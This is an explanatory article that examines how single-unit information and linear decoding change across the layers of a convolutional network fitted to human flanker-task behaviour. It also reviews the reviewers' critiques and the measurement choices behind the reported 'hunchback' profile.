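# Single-unit information across the layers of deep networks: non-monotonic profiles and the shift from specialised units to distributed codes

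## Units, information and codes: the terms needed

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of stages called layers. Each layer consists of many simple elements, or units, and a researcher can record the activity of every unit while the network runs. From these recordings, the researcher can measure how much a single unit's activity reveals about some property of the input, such as the direction an arrow points, and how well a simple classifier recovers that property from all the units of a layer together.

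The information carried by single units and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole layer need not rise and fall together. In some networks, a classifier can read the direction almost perfectly from a late layer, although the average unit there carries less information about it than the average unit two layers earlier. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in a network for visual decisions in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*. They interpreted the decline in single-unit information as a sign that the network had shifted from specialised units to a code spread over many units. How well the results support that interpretation depends on what each measure captures.

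### Layers, channels and activations

Much of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, a design for images. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes them step by step. The basic component is a filter, a small grid of weights. The network places the filter at every location in the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, and high values in it mark the places where the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter in a layer produces one feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero, which is called rectification or ReLU, and usually shrinks each map by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps.

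In AlexNet, the image classifier that made such networks popular in 2012, the first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and the fifth has 256 filters (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*).

A channel is a filter together with its map. It yields one number per location, whereas most measures of information need one number per image. Jaffe and colleagues define a channel's activation as the largest value anywhere in its map after rectification. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also treat each filter as one unit, and use its peak activation to test whether it can detect, for example, airplanes. The maximum preserves how strongly a pattern appears but not where, so the analysis misses anything that a layer encodes only through the position of activity within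 its maps.

The last layers of a convolutional network are usually fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, gives the example of AlexNet's sixth layer, which combines all maps and locations of the fifth into 4,096 units, each with its own unrestricted set of input weights. These units need no summary because each is already a single number. A "unit" is therefore a channel reduced to one number in a convolutional layer and an individual element in a fully connected one. For a layer with K units, running N images through the network gives a table of N rows and K columns, and all the measures below are computed from that table.

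### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. In *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) explain it as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a variable's value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An arrow that points left, right, up or down with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, because one question is needed to find whether it is horizontal or vertical and a second to find which way it points. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits.

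Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With X for a unit's activity and Y for the variable of interest,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, once X is known. Timme and Lapish illustrate the calculation with two linked coins. Their probabilities serve equally well for a unit that is either active or silent and an arrow that points either left or right:

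| | Arrow left | Arrow right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unit silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The arrow's direction alone has an entropy of 1 bit. If the unit is active, the arrow points left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If the unit is silent, these probabilities are reversed and the uncertainty is the same. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If the unit's activity were independent of the arrow's direction, all four cells would hold 0.25, every logarithm in the sum would be zero, and the mutual information would be zero.

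Mutual information is symmetric, so the arrow carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the arrow. This information can never exceed the entropy of either. The measure also ignores the sign of a response, so exchanging the two columns, which makes the unit fall silent for left arrows, still gives 0.28 bits. This is one case of a general limit that Timme and Lapish stress, which is that mutual information measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other but does not model how they do so.

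Variables with more values have more entropy to explain. A property with seven equally likely values has 2.81 bits, against 2 for the four directions, so raw information values for the two are hard to compare. The usual remedy is to divide by the entropy of the variable:

normalised information = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

This fraction runs from 0, when the unit reveals nothing, to 1, when it settles the value completely. In the table it is 0.28, because H(Y) happens to be 1 bit. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) describe a layer by averaging this fraction over its units, and Jaffe and colleagues follow them. (*Prune and distill* uses the letters the other way round from Jaffe and colleagues, with X for the image property and Y for the activation.) The information profile is this average plotted against depth. A profile that climbs to a peak at intermediate depth and then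 falls is called a "hunchback". Real activations vary continuously, so researchers first sort them into bins, which causes its own problems.

### Reading a variable from a whole layer

The activity of a whole layer can be pictured geometrically. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) describe the standard picture for neurons, a space with one axis per neuron in which the activity at any moment is a point. For a network layer, each image gives one point. A linear decoder bases its decision on a weighted sum of the activations. Computing this sum amounts to projecting the points onto one line through the space.

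Jaffe and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of points with a flat boundary and makes the margin between them as wide as possible. For four arrow directions, they train four of these classifiers, each to separate one direction from the other three, and choose the direction whose classifier gives the highest score. They then measure held-out accuracy, the accuracy on images not used in training. This matters because a decoder with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit chance features of its training images. With four equally frequent directions, guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

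The decoder is restricted to weighted sums because a sufficiently flexible classifier could learn to recognise the arrow from the raw pixels, so its success on a layer's activations would show little about what the layer had computed. A linear decoder can succeed only if the layer already holds the variable in an accessible form, and a unit in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Failure is less informative, since the layer may hold the variable in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Jazayeri and Ostojic also point out that an experimenter can apply a linear decoder to any brain area without any prior reason to think that the brain reads the area in that way.

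It is also hard to infer what individual units contribute from a decoder, even when it establishes that the population carries information about a stimulus. *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission*, a study of simulated neurons, uses mutual information for this reason.

### Specialised units, distributed codes and mixed selectivity

Suppose a layer has four units, each active for a different one of four arrow directions and silent for the other three. These are specialised, or selective, units, meaning that each responds chiefly to one value of one variable. A decoder can always identify the direction from which unit is active. The left unit alone carries 0.81 bits about direction, or 0.41 after division by 2 bits. This is below 1 because any of the other three directions is possible when the unit is silent.

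Another layer might have 400 units that are far less reliable. Half of them respond slightly more to left and up than to right and down, with each unit active for 60 per cent of the images in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. The other half respond more to left and right than to up and down, by the same margin. Each unit now carries about 0.03 bits, a normalised value of 0.015. If the units' errors are independent, a decoder that sums the activity within each half finds the direction in more than 99 per cent of images. This is a distributed code, also called an ensemble-level code, in which the variable can be read from the joint activity of many units that are each only weakly informative. Decoding is almost as good as in the layer of specialised units, although single-unit information is nearly thirty times lower.

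High single-unit information does not prove that a unit is specialised. An on/off unit can carry at most 1 bit, which it does when it is active for exactly two of the four directions, such as left and up. This unit cannot distinguish left from up, but its normalised information is 0.5, higher than that of a perfect left detector.

"Specialised" has no single agreed measure either. Gale and colleagues compare several:

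- Localist selectivity is the strictest. Every image of one class must activate the unit more than any image outside the class.
- Precision is the share of one class among the images that activate the unit most, typically the top 60. Some researchers call a unit an object detector if the share exceeds 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity compares averages: (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A), where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for class A and μ_¬A its mean for everything else.

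A unit can score well on precision and still miss most images of its favoured class, because precision counts only the top 60 images. The third index can also mislead, because the two averages it compares can be far apart even when the underlying responses overlap heavily.

A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to combinations of several variables. The arrow is now a target surrounded by other arrows, the flankers, which also point in one of four directions and which the network should ignore. A unit that is active only when the target points left and the flankers point up has mixed selectivity. If all sixteen combinations are equally likely, it carries 0.13 bits about target direction, or 0.07 after normalisation, although its activity identifies that combination without error. With sixteen such units, one for each combination, a linear decoder can recover the target direction perfectly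 by adding up the four units that share each target direction. With different weights, it can recover the flanker direction from the same units just as easily.

This example is also relevant to the 400 unreliable units. A trained network ordinarily gives the same response to the same image, so a unit whose activity varies among images with the same target must be responding to something else in them. Much of what looks like noise in a unit's relation to one variable may be sensitivity to another.

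In the geometric picture, a variable with its own specialised units lies along particular axes of the space. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, where groups of neurons with different functions overlap, the variables no longer line up with the axes. Single-unit information depends on that alignment because it is measured along one axis at a time, whereas a linear decoder can use any line through the space.

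### Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension

Researchers often report the dimensionality of a layer's activity next to its information profile, and they use the word for two different things.

The participation ratio describes how evenly the cloud of points spreads through the space. Its ingredients are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix of the activations, which are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular lines, beginning with the line along which it is longest:

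PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If all the variance lies along one line, the participation ratio is 1. If K units spread it equally over K lines, the ratio is K. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count of the eigenvalues that differ from zero. A tiny variance along one more line would raise a strict count by one but would barely change the participation ratio. The paper also shows that estimates from small samples are heavily biased.

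The meaning of the ratio depends on what the researcher subtracts first. Chun and colleagues subtract each unit's mean over all images. Jaffe and colleagues subtract the mean for each target direction separately, so only the variation among images with the same target remains. Their "dimensionality of target representations" therefore describes the spread within each of the four groups, not the distances between them.

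Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the activity lies. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the example of a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one angle fixes any position on it, even though a flat ring occupies two linear dimensions and a warped one three or more. For a flat circle with points spread evenly around it, the participation ratio is 2. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses a spiral that winds through ten-dimensional space. Its variance extends over all ten axes, yet distance along the curve is enough to locate any point. Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. A long, thin strip with variances of 100 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.02.

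A formal definition, one of two in Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, looks at a small ball of radius r around a point x and at the share μ(B(x,r)) of the data inside it:

d(x) = lim (r→0) log μ(B(x,r)) / log r

In a cloud of points with intrinsic dimension d, the share of points within a small radius r of a given point shrinks as r to the power d. Halving the radius therefore halves the share on a curve and cuts it to a quarter on a surface. Common estimators infer d from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension is thus a local property, while the participation ratio is computed from the whole cloud.

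Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a bounded factor, as most standard components do. But published estimates often rise through the early layers, so that rise must reflect something other than intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that it reflects how widely the variance spreads over linear directions, which is much closer to what the participation ratio measures.

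## The flanker-task network in which the profile was found

The information profile came from a study with a different main aim. Psychologists describe quick decisions with evidence accumulation models, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. These models fit people's choices and response times closely, but they start from a few abstract quantities and leave out how the visual system turns an image into evidence. Jaffe and colleagues put a convolutional network in front of an accumulation model and fitted the two together, as the visual accumulator model (VAM), to the behaviour of individual people. To find out how the VAM separates the relevant part of an image from the rest, they recorded the units of every layer and found the hunchback.

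### Lost in Migration

The behaviour came from Lost in Migration, a game on the brain-training platform Lumosity. Each image shows a small flock of arrow-shaped birds. The player presses the arrow key that matches the direction of the central bird, the target, and ignores the birds around it, the flankers. The score rewards speed as well as accuracy.

The game is a variant of the flanker task, a standard test of selective attention in which the arrows usually point only left or right. In Lost in Migration, the target and the flankers can each point left, right, up or down. The flock takes one of seven layouts: a horizontal line, a vertical line, a cross, or a V facing one of four directions. It can appear almost anywhere in a 640 by 480 pixel window.

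A trial is congruent if the target and the flankers point the same way, and incongruent if they do not. People are slower and less accurate on incongruent trials. Psychologists treat the size of this difference, called the congruency effect, as a measure of how well a person can ignore distractions.

Jaffe and colleagues chose 75 Lumosity users, aged 23 to 87, who had played the game at least 200 times. They used 25,000 trials from each person, starting with the fiftieth game so that early learning would not affect the results. About half of these trials were congruent. The researchers discarded responses of 250 milliseconds or less, as well as response times extremely far from the person's median. They used 16,250 of each person's trials to train the model, 3,750 to monitor training, and 5,000 to test it.

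They also simplified the images by removing the score and the clock, replacing the game's changing background with a single shade of blue, and shrinking each image to 128 by 128 pixels. The public dataset, *Data and models for "An image-computable model of speeded decision-making"* (Jaffe, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), lists the target direction, flanker direction, layout, and horizontal and vertical position for every trial. These five properties and the drawings of the birds are enough to redraw any image. Nothing else varies between test images, which makes it easier to say what a unit could be responding to.

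### From pixels to a response time

The network has six convolutional layers, with 64, 64, 128, 128, 128 and 256 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Every filter is 3 by 3. After each convolution, the network sets negative values to zero, rescales each map to a common mean and spread, and halves its height and width by max-pooling. As the maps shrink, each position depends on a larger patch of the image. The patch is 3 pixels wide in layer 1, 18 in layer 3, 38 in layer 4 and 78 in layer 5, and is larger than the whole image in layer 6.

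The first two layers started with weights from VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and the remaining layers started with random weights. Training then adjusted all the layers.

The fully connected layer feeds four outputs, one for each direction. These outputs are mean drift rates, the average speeds at which evidence for the four directions accumulates. The second part of the VAM, a linear ballistic accumulator, turns them into a choice and a response time:

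1. For each direction k, the model draws a drift rate dₖ from a normal distribution. Its mean is the network's output vₖ and its standard deviation is 1.
2. For each direction, the model also draws a starting level aₖ at random between 0 and a fixed maximum A.
3. Evidence for each direction changes in a straight line at the rate dₖ. The first direction to reach the threshold b becomes the choice.
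4. The response time is the time this took plus a constant t₀, which covers early sensory processing and the movement of the finger.

For the winning direction, then,

response time = (b − aₖ) / dₖ + t₀

If the threshold is 1.5 and "left" starts at 0.3 with a drift rate of 3 per second, "left" reaches the threshold after 0.4 seconds. With a t₀ of 0.2 seconds, the response comes at 0.6 seconds. If "up" starts at 0.5 with a drift rate of 1 per second, it would need 1 second to reach the threshold, so it loses. All the randomness enters after the network, so the same image always produces the same activity in every layer and the same four mean drift rates.

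Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate VAM to each participant. If trial i has image sᵢ, choice cᵢ and response time tᵢ, the model assigns the whole record the probability

p(b, A, t₀) × ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ, cᵢ | vᵢ, b, A, t₀), where vᵢ = CNN(sᵢ)

The first factor is a prior distribution over the three accumulator parameters. The second is the probability of each observed choice and response time, given the drift rates that the network computes from the image. This probability has an exact formula, so the fitting procedure can trace errors in predicted response times back through the accumulator to every filter in the network. Variational inference fits the model by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the observed behaviour. It yields one best value for each network weight and an approximate probability distribution for b, A and t₀.

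Ten of the 85 attempted fits failed. Three models never performed above chance, and seven settled into a state in which almost every trial had only negative drift rates. The analyses cover the remaining 75.

A classifier trained on correct answers needs only the target direction, but the VAM is trained on behaviour, so its fit also improves if it uses anything else in the image that predicts whether a particular participant will be slow or wrong. Response times depended on layout in 60 of the 75 participants, on horizontal position in 72 and on vertical position in 69. Keeping such information in the late layers could therefore improve the fit, even though it is irrelevant to the correct answer. The task-optimised models, identical networks trained on correct answers, kept more single-unit information about direction in layers 5 and 6 than the VAM did.

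On the test trials, the fitted models reproduced the main differences between people. Across the 75 model-participant pairs, the correlation was 0.99 for mean response time, 0.91 for accuracy, 0.77 for the congruency effect on response time and 0.92 for the congruency effect on accuracy. The congruency effects come from differences in drift rates. When the flankers disagree with the target, the target's mean drift rate is lower, so correct responses take longer. The flankers' direction also has a less negative mean drift rate than the other wrong directions, so it wins more often on a random draw.

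### Target direction, layer by layer

For the recordings, Jaffe and colleagues showed each trained network its 5,000 test images. They analysed only the incongruent ones, roughly 2,500 per network, because on congruent trials a decoder could identify the target direction perfectly from the flankers alone.

The two directions remain dependent under this restriction. If the flankers point left on an incongruent trial, the target must point in one of the other three directions. If these are equally likely, a decoder given only the flanker direction is right 33 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. A unit that detects left-pointing flankers perfectly, but receives no information about the target, still carries 0.12 bits about target direction, a normalised value of 0.06. A small part of the profile for targets may therefore come from units that respond to flankers.

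The table shows the two measures of target coding that vary most with depth, averaged over the 75 models at each layer.

| Layer | Units | Single-unit information about target direction | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 64 | rising | rising slightly |
| Convolutional 2 | 64 | rising | rising slightly |
| Convolutional 3 | 128 | rising | rising slightly |
| Convolutional 4 | 128 | peak of the hunchback | rising slightly |
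| Convolutional 5 | 128 | falling | rising sharply |
| Convolutional 6 | 256 | falling | rising sharply |
| Fully connected | 1,024 | sharp increase | sharp drop |

A linear decoder using layer 1 activations identifies the target direction in 27 per cent of images, close to chance. With layer 2 activations, it still succeeds in fewer than half. Accuracy rises above 90 per cent in layer 3 and to at least 97 per cent in layer 4. It stays high in layers 5 and 6, even though the average unit becomes less informative there.

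Some of the poor performance in the first two layers is expected, because the analysis keeps only each channel's largest value. A filter that sees a patch 3 pixels wide might register a left-pointing edge, but its maximum would not show whether the edge belonged to the target or a flanker. Telling them apart requires a patch wide enough to show where a bird is in the flock.

The network's layout does not provide an equally simple explanation for the fall after layer 4. Layers 4 and 5 both have 128 channels, so the first step of the fall cannot come from spreading the same information over more units. Dead units cannot be lowering the average either, because Jaffe and colleagues excluded every unit that responded to none of the images. The average still includes units that respond to only a few images.

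The 75 models were trained on different people's images and responses, so the profile does not depend on one player's habits. But they share one architecture, and Jaffe and colleagues set all their starting weights with the same random seed. We therefore cannot infer from their agreement that the peak would fall in the same layer, or that the information would drop as far, in a network with different starting weights or a different depth.

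### Selective and complex units

An average over units cannot show whether every unit has become slightly less informative or whether a few good detectors have disappeared. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also sorted the units of each layer by the form of their response. They began with an analysis of variance, which tests whether a unit's mean activity differs among the four target directions at all, and kept the units for which the p-value was below 0.001. They then compared the directions in pairs and divided these units into three classes:

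- A selective (+) unit is significantly more active for one direction than for each of the other three.
- A selective (−) unit is significantly less active for one direction than for each of the other three.
- A complex unit varies with target direction but has no clear preference of either kind. A unit that is equally active for left and up, and equally quiet for right and down, belongs here.

Some units meet both of the first two descriptions, for example by responding most to left, least to down and moderately to the other two. A further test compared the strength of these units' two responses. Each unit went into the class of its stronger response, or into the complex class if neither was clearly stronger.

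The share of units selective for one direction rose steadily from layer 2 to layer 4, and most of these were selective (+). The share of selective (+) units then fell between layers 4 and 6, while the shares of selective (−) and complex units grew. This shift is the most direct evidence that the form of the code changes, because it concerns how units respond and not only how informative they are.

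The change of classes does not explain the fall in information. A unit that is silent only for left is as informative as one that fires only for left, and a perfect complex unit, active for two directions and silent for two, is more informative than either. If equally reliable units of the other two classes had replaced the selective (+) units, single-unit information would have stayed level or risen. So responses to different target directions must also have come to overlap more.

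The classes cannot show that overlap because they depend on statistical significance, not the size of the difference. With some 600 incongruent images for each direction, a unit qualifies as selective (+) if its mean for one direction is about a fifth of a standard deviation above its means for the other three. A unit with so small a difference would be nearly useless as a detector. A layer could keep the same share of selective (+) units while each became much less selective, or lose many of them but keep its few highly selective ones.

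Complex units are easy to confuse with units that have mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one variable. The tests looked only at target direction, so a complex unit responds to more than one direction but may or may not also respond to the flankers, the layout or the position.

### Flankers, layout and position

Jaffe and colleagues ran the same two analyses on the features that a player should ignore. A linear decoder's accuracy for flanker direction and layout started low, rose in the middle layers and fell in the later ones. For horizontal and vertical position, accuracy kept rising until the second-to-last layer and then dropped slightly. Single-unit information about all these features had a pronounced hunchback profile.

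As with target direction, a linear decoder could still read flanker direction well from the late layers, although the average unit had lost much of its information about it. Jaffe and colleagues took this as a second sign of a shift from units selective for particular features to a distributed code. The decoding results for layout are less useful for identifying such a shift, because when decoding and single-unit information fall together, the layer may simply be discarding the feature.

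In the late layers, the average unit becomes less informative about the target direction and also about the flankers, the layout and the position, each taken separately. If a unit's activity varies among images with the same target direction, the cause must be one of the other three properties, so a unit that loses information about the target might be expected to gain information about one of them. The parallel declines therefore leave it unclear what the late units respond to.

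This can happen in at least two ways. Units may respond to combinations of variables, such as a left target in a vertical line, so that examining the variables one at a time misses much of the information the units carry. That would be mixed selectivity, and it would support the idea of a distributed code. Alternatively, the units' activity may have become less varied on the scale used to measure it. The calculation sorts each unit's activity into ten bins, and if nearly all images fall into one or two of them, the unit can carry little measured information about anything. Differences in position smaller than the steps into which the analysis divided the game window could also contribute. The profiles alone do not distinguish between these possibilities.

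Jaffe and colleagues also tested whether the code for the target depends on its surroundings. They trained a decoder on images that shared one value of an irrelevant feature, such as the vertical-line layout, and tested it on images with all the other values. If different units signalled the target in different layouts, the decoder would fail on the new ones. For every feature, its accuracy began near chance in the first layer and rose steadily with depth, so the later layers represent the target in a form that carries over to new settings.

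Accuracy was lowest for flanker direction, reaching only about 60 per cent in the deepest layers. Jaffe and colleagues attributed this to the flankers' influence on the network, since in most of its errors on incongruent trials it chose the flankers' direction. But the test itself may have limited accuracy. It used only incongruent images, so a decoder trained on images with downward flankers never saw a downward target and could not learn to give that answer. If all directions were equally common, a third of its test images had a downward target, so it could not have scored above 67 per cent. A score of 60 per cent is close to that limit and gives little reason to think that the late layers use a separate code for the target under each flanker direction.

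### The inference to a distributed code

Jaffe and colleagues interpreted the fall in single-unit information between layer 4 and layer 6 as a sign that units become less and less selective for particular target directions. Since decoding from the whole layer remained high, they wrote that this "suggests a transition" from "specialized 'target neurons'" to "a more distributed, ensemble-level code". They compared the change to one along the cortical hierarchy, where higher areas have fewer neurons that respond to a single feature and more with mixed selectivity.

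Jaffe and colleagues found further support in the participation ratio, which rises sharply in the two layers where single-unit information falls. In their account, units with mixed selectivity produce activity that varies along many dimensions, and a linear decoder can then extract any task-relevant feature. The high dimensionality may also help the VAM capture the many ways layout and position affected people's responses. In the fully connected layer, the ratio drops and single-unit information rises again. They suggested that both changes may reflect the need to settle on one direction just before the output.

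The participation ratio is weaker support than the matching curves suggest. The ratio covers only variation among images with the same target, so a rise means that differences in flankers, layout and position spread over more directions of the activity space. It does not show that information about the target has spread over more units. A layer could keep a few excellent target detectors and still have a high ratio because its other units respond to everything else in many different ways. The change in unit classes makes that less likely for this network.

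### What the reviewers questioned

The journal *eLife* publishes papers with their reviews, so the discussion of this inference is public. Jaffe and colleagues worded the inference more strongly in the first version, from June 2024, where they called the combination of falling single-unit information and high decoding accuracy "especially noteworthy" because it "implies" a transition to a distributed code.

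One reviewer asked Jaffe and colleagues to explain why this was "the only reasonable explanation" and added that many others seemed possible. They replied that they had clarified the passage and made its language more tentative. They separated the observation about single units from the conclusion about the layer and changed "implies" to "suggests". In the reply, they did not name a competing explanation or report an analysis that would exclude one. Later in the published article, when comparing with the task-optimised models, they still say that the dissociation implies a transition.

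Another reviewer found the account of the decoding results clear and convincing but called the interpretation of the hunchback "somewhat of a stretch". The reviewer also asked what a mutual information of 0.1 means. Jaffe and colleagues answered that they had normalised the values to run from 0 to 1, and they added this range to the figure legends. Readers still cannot tell from the range whether a unit at 0.1 is a mediocre detector of one direction or responds weakly to several.

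The same reviewer proposed testing a network with only three or four layers, so that the VAM's accumulator would take its input from the more specialised units instead of from the later layers, where the code is supposedly distributed. Jaffe and colleagues replied that in preliminary trials, networks with three to five layers generally failed to reach human accuracy, and that they had not examined the units of those networks. They added that networks of different depth have different numbers of parameters, which would complicate any comparison. The failure of the shallow networks shows that the later layers help with the task, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how widely the code is distributed.

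The first reviewer made a more general complaint that the discussion section contained "many just-so stories". In response, Jaffe and colleagues marked two of their explanations as speculation. One was the proposal that mixed selectivity contributes to the high dimensionality of layers 5 and 6. This proposal connects the participation ratio to the distributed code, so an important link in the argument is speculative by their own description.

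The reviewers also disputed the word "richer", which the first version used for the VAM's representations. One of them, playing devil's advocate, noted that the VAM reproduces human errors and said that the expansion of dimensionality could be "merely a side-effect of poor performance". Jaffe and colleagues replaced "richer" with "more complex".

### Doubts about the fit to human behaviour

The most persistent criticism was about how well the model matched human behaviour. Reproducing the average congruency effect is a modest test, because psychologists also study how the effect changes with response speed. They use delta plots, which show the congruency effect on response time separately for fast and slow responses, and conditional accuracy functions, which show how accuracy varies with response speed.

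The VAM reproduced the upward slope of the participants' delta plots, but not their exact level. On incongruent trials, its conditional accuracy function sloped in the opposite direction from the participants', because the models made more errors when they responded slowly, whereas people made more when they responded quickly.

A reviewer argued that this failure came from the model's design. In several established theories of the flanker task, the flankers' influence is strong at first and fades during the trial, so the fastest responses are the most error-prone. The VAM cannot represent a fading influence, because it computes one set of mean drift rates for each image and the drawn rates stay constant until the response. In the first version of the paper, Jaffe and colleagues tried to improve the fit by training five separate models for each person, one for each range of response times.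 They removed this analysis after reviewers objected that predicting a response would require knowing its response time in advance.

Jaffe and colleagues accepted that a full account would probably need drift rates that change over time. They argued that differences between people in the average congruency effect are worth explaining in their own right, and that the geometry of the network's activity could explain them alongside some process that unfolds during the trial. The reviewer was not fully persuaded, because in a model with changing drift rates the whole effect might arise in the decision stage, and the geometry they found in the visual network might then be unnecessary.

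Another objection was that the VAM adds all its noise after the network, whereas psychologists usually attribute much of the variation in drift rates to the senses. Jaffe and colleagues replied that the added noise could stand for sensory variation they had not modelled. Even so, the activity of the units they recorded did not contain this noise. In a noisy visual system, weakly informative units would be less reliable from one moment to the next, and a distributed code would have to average over that noise as well as over differences between images.

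The misfit matters for the comparison with the brain, but it does not affect the measurements of the network itself. Training on human responses shaped the late layers, where single-unit information falls. If the VAM matches people's average performance through a different process from the one people use, its late layers may have developed a code that human vision does not share. *eLife*'s editors rated the evidence "incomplete" in 2024 and "solid" in the final version of 2025, while noting that a gap remained between the model and the behavioural data.

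## How single-unit information is measured and what its values mean

A value of 0.1 cannot be interpreted from the 0-to-1 range that Jaffe and colleagues gave their reviewer alone, because the same unit can score quite differently depending on how a researcher reduces a channel to one number, bins its activity and selects the images. Some of these choices barely affect the information profile for target direction, while others could change its shape.

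### From activations to a layer average

The calculation for one layer and one variable has six steps:

1. Run N images through the trained network and record one number for each unit and image.
2. Divide the range of each unit's activity into R bins, and replace every activation with the number of its bin.
3. Count the images in each combination of bin and value of the variable. Ten bins and four directions give a table of 40 cells.
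4. Divide each count by N and use the resulting fractions as the probabilities p(x,y) in the formula for mutual information.
5. Divide the result by the entropy of the variable, H(Y).
6. Average over the units of the layer.

The second step leaves the most room for choice. Jaffe and colleagues used ten "equally-sized" bins, which could mean bins of equal width or bins that hold equal numbers of images. Suppose a channel's activation is near 0.8 for left-pointing targets and near 0.2 for all others, except for one unusual image with an activation of 10. Bins of equal width would be about 1 wide, so every other image would fall in the lowest bin and the measured information would be almost zero. Bins with equal counts would recover 0.71 of the 0.81 bits the channel carries. They would miss the rest because left-pointing targets make up the top quarter of the images, so one of the ten bins would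 mix them with other targets.

Using bins with equal counts causes a different problem after the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a unit outputs zero for 60 per cent of the images, all those zeros fall in the same bin, and only about five of the ten bins are used.

The choice of equal-width bins would matter for the profile if late channels responded very strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. These bins would then lower the measured information in late layers even where the weak responses still separated the directions. Repeating the calculation with other bins would test this. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, a study of human brain recordings, repeated its own calculation with 3, 5, 7 and 9 bins and found the same qualitative patterns. Jaffe and colleagues report only the ten-bin result, but their models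 are public, so the check would be easy to run.

### What counts as a unit

Muratore and colleagues measured single-unit information in the image classifier VGG-16. Jaffe and colleagues cite them for dividing by the entropy but made almost every other choice differently.

| Choice | Flanker network (VAM) | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in a convolutional layer | a whole channel, reduced to its largest value | one filter at one location |
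| Point of recording | after the ReLU | before the ReLU |
| Units per layer | all that respond to at least one image | 250 chosen at random |
| Images | about 2,500 per model | 1,500, or fewer for edges and corners |
| Bins | 10 | 20 of equal width |
| Correction for small samples | none described | Panzeri–Treves method |

A unit's output carries at least as much information before the ReLU as after it. A unit with values of −3, −2, −1 and 1 for the four directions identifies each one, which is worth 2 bits. After the ReLU, the first three values become zero, so the unit only distinguishes the fourth direction from the other three, which is worth 0.81 bits. The information measured after the ReLU is more relevant to the next layer, which never receives the negative values. Muratore and colleagues found that their profiles for image features such as contrast largely kept their shape when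 they measured after the ReLU.

In the VAM, reducing each map to its maximum discards far more detail in the early layers than in the late ones. A map in layer 1 has 128 by 128 positions, so one number replaces 16,384, whereas a map in layer 6 is 4 by 4, so one number replaces 16. The fully connected layer has no maps and needs no reduction. Each of its units has a separate weight for each of its 1,024 inputs, which come from four positions in each of 256 channels.

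The definition of a unit therefore changes exactly where single-unit information rises again. A channel in layer 6 might be active in the top half of its map for one target direction and equally active in the bottom half for another. Its maximum would be the same for both, so the table would show no difference. A fully connected unit could separate the two directions perfectly by weighting the halves differently. Some of the final rise may come from this change of definition. Measuring single positions in layer 6, as Muratore and colleagues did in VGG-16, would show how much.

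Some of the single-unit information measured in the VAM may not reach the next layer, because Jaffe and colleagues took each map's maximum before the network rescaled the map. After each ReLU, the network rescales every map to a common mean and spread for each image. If left-pointing targets doubled every value in a map, the maximum would also double, and the channel would look informative about direction. The rescaling would then undo the doubling, so the next layer would receive the same map as before.

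Excluding silent units also matters because their share varied between layers. If 32 of a layer's 128 channels are silent and the other 96 average 0.10, the published value is 0.10, whereas the average over all 128 is 0.075. A unit that responds to only one of 2,500 images is still included in the average, although it can carry at most 0.005 bits. The profile describes the typical active unit, so a layer with many nearly silent units will have a low average even if a few of its units are highly informative.

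### The scale from 0 to 1

With four equally likely directions, a unit scores 1 only if it has a different activity level for each direction. A perfect detector of one direction carries only 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3 = 0.81 bits, or 0.41 after normalisation. The values below come from the same kind of calculation, and all but the first are for units that are either active or silent.

| Unit | Bits | Normalised |
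|---|---|---|
| A different level of activity for each direction | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Active for exactly two directions | 1.00 | 0.50 |
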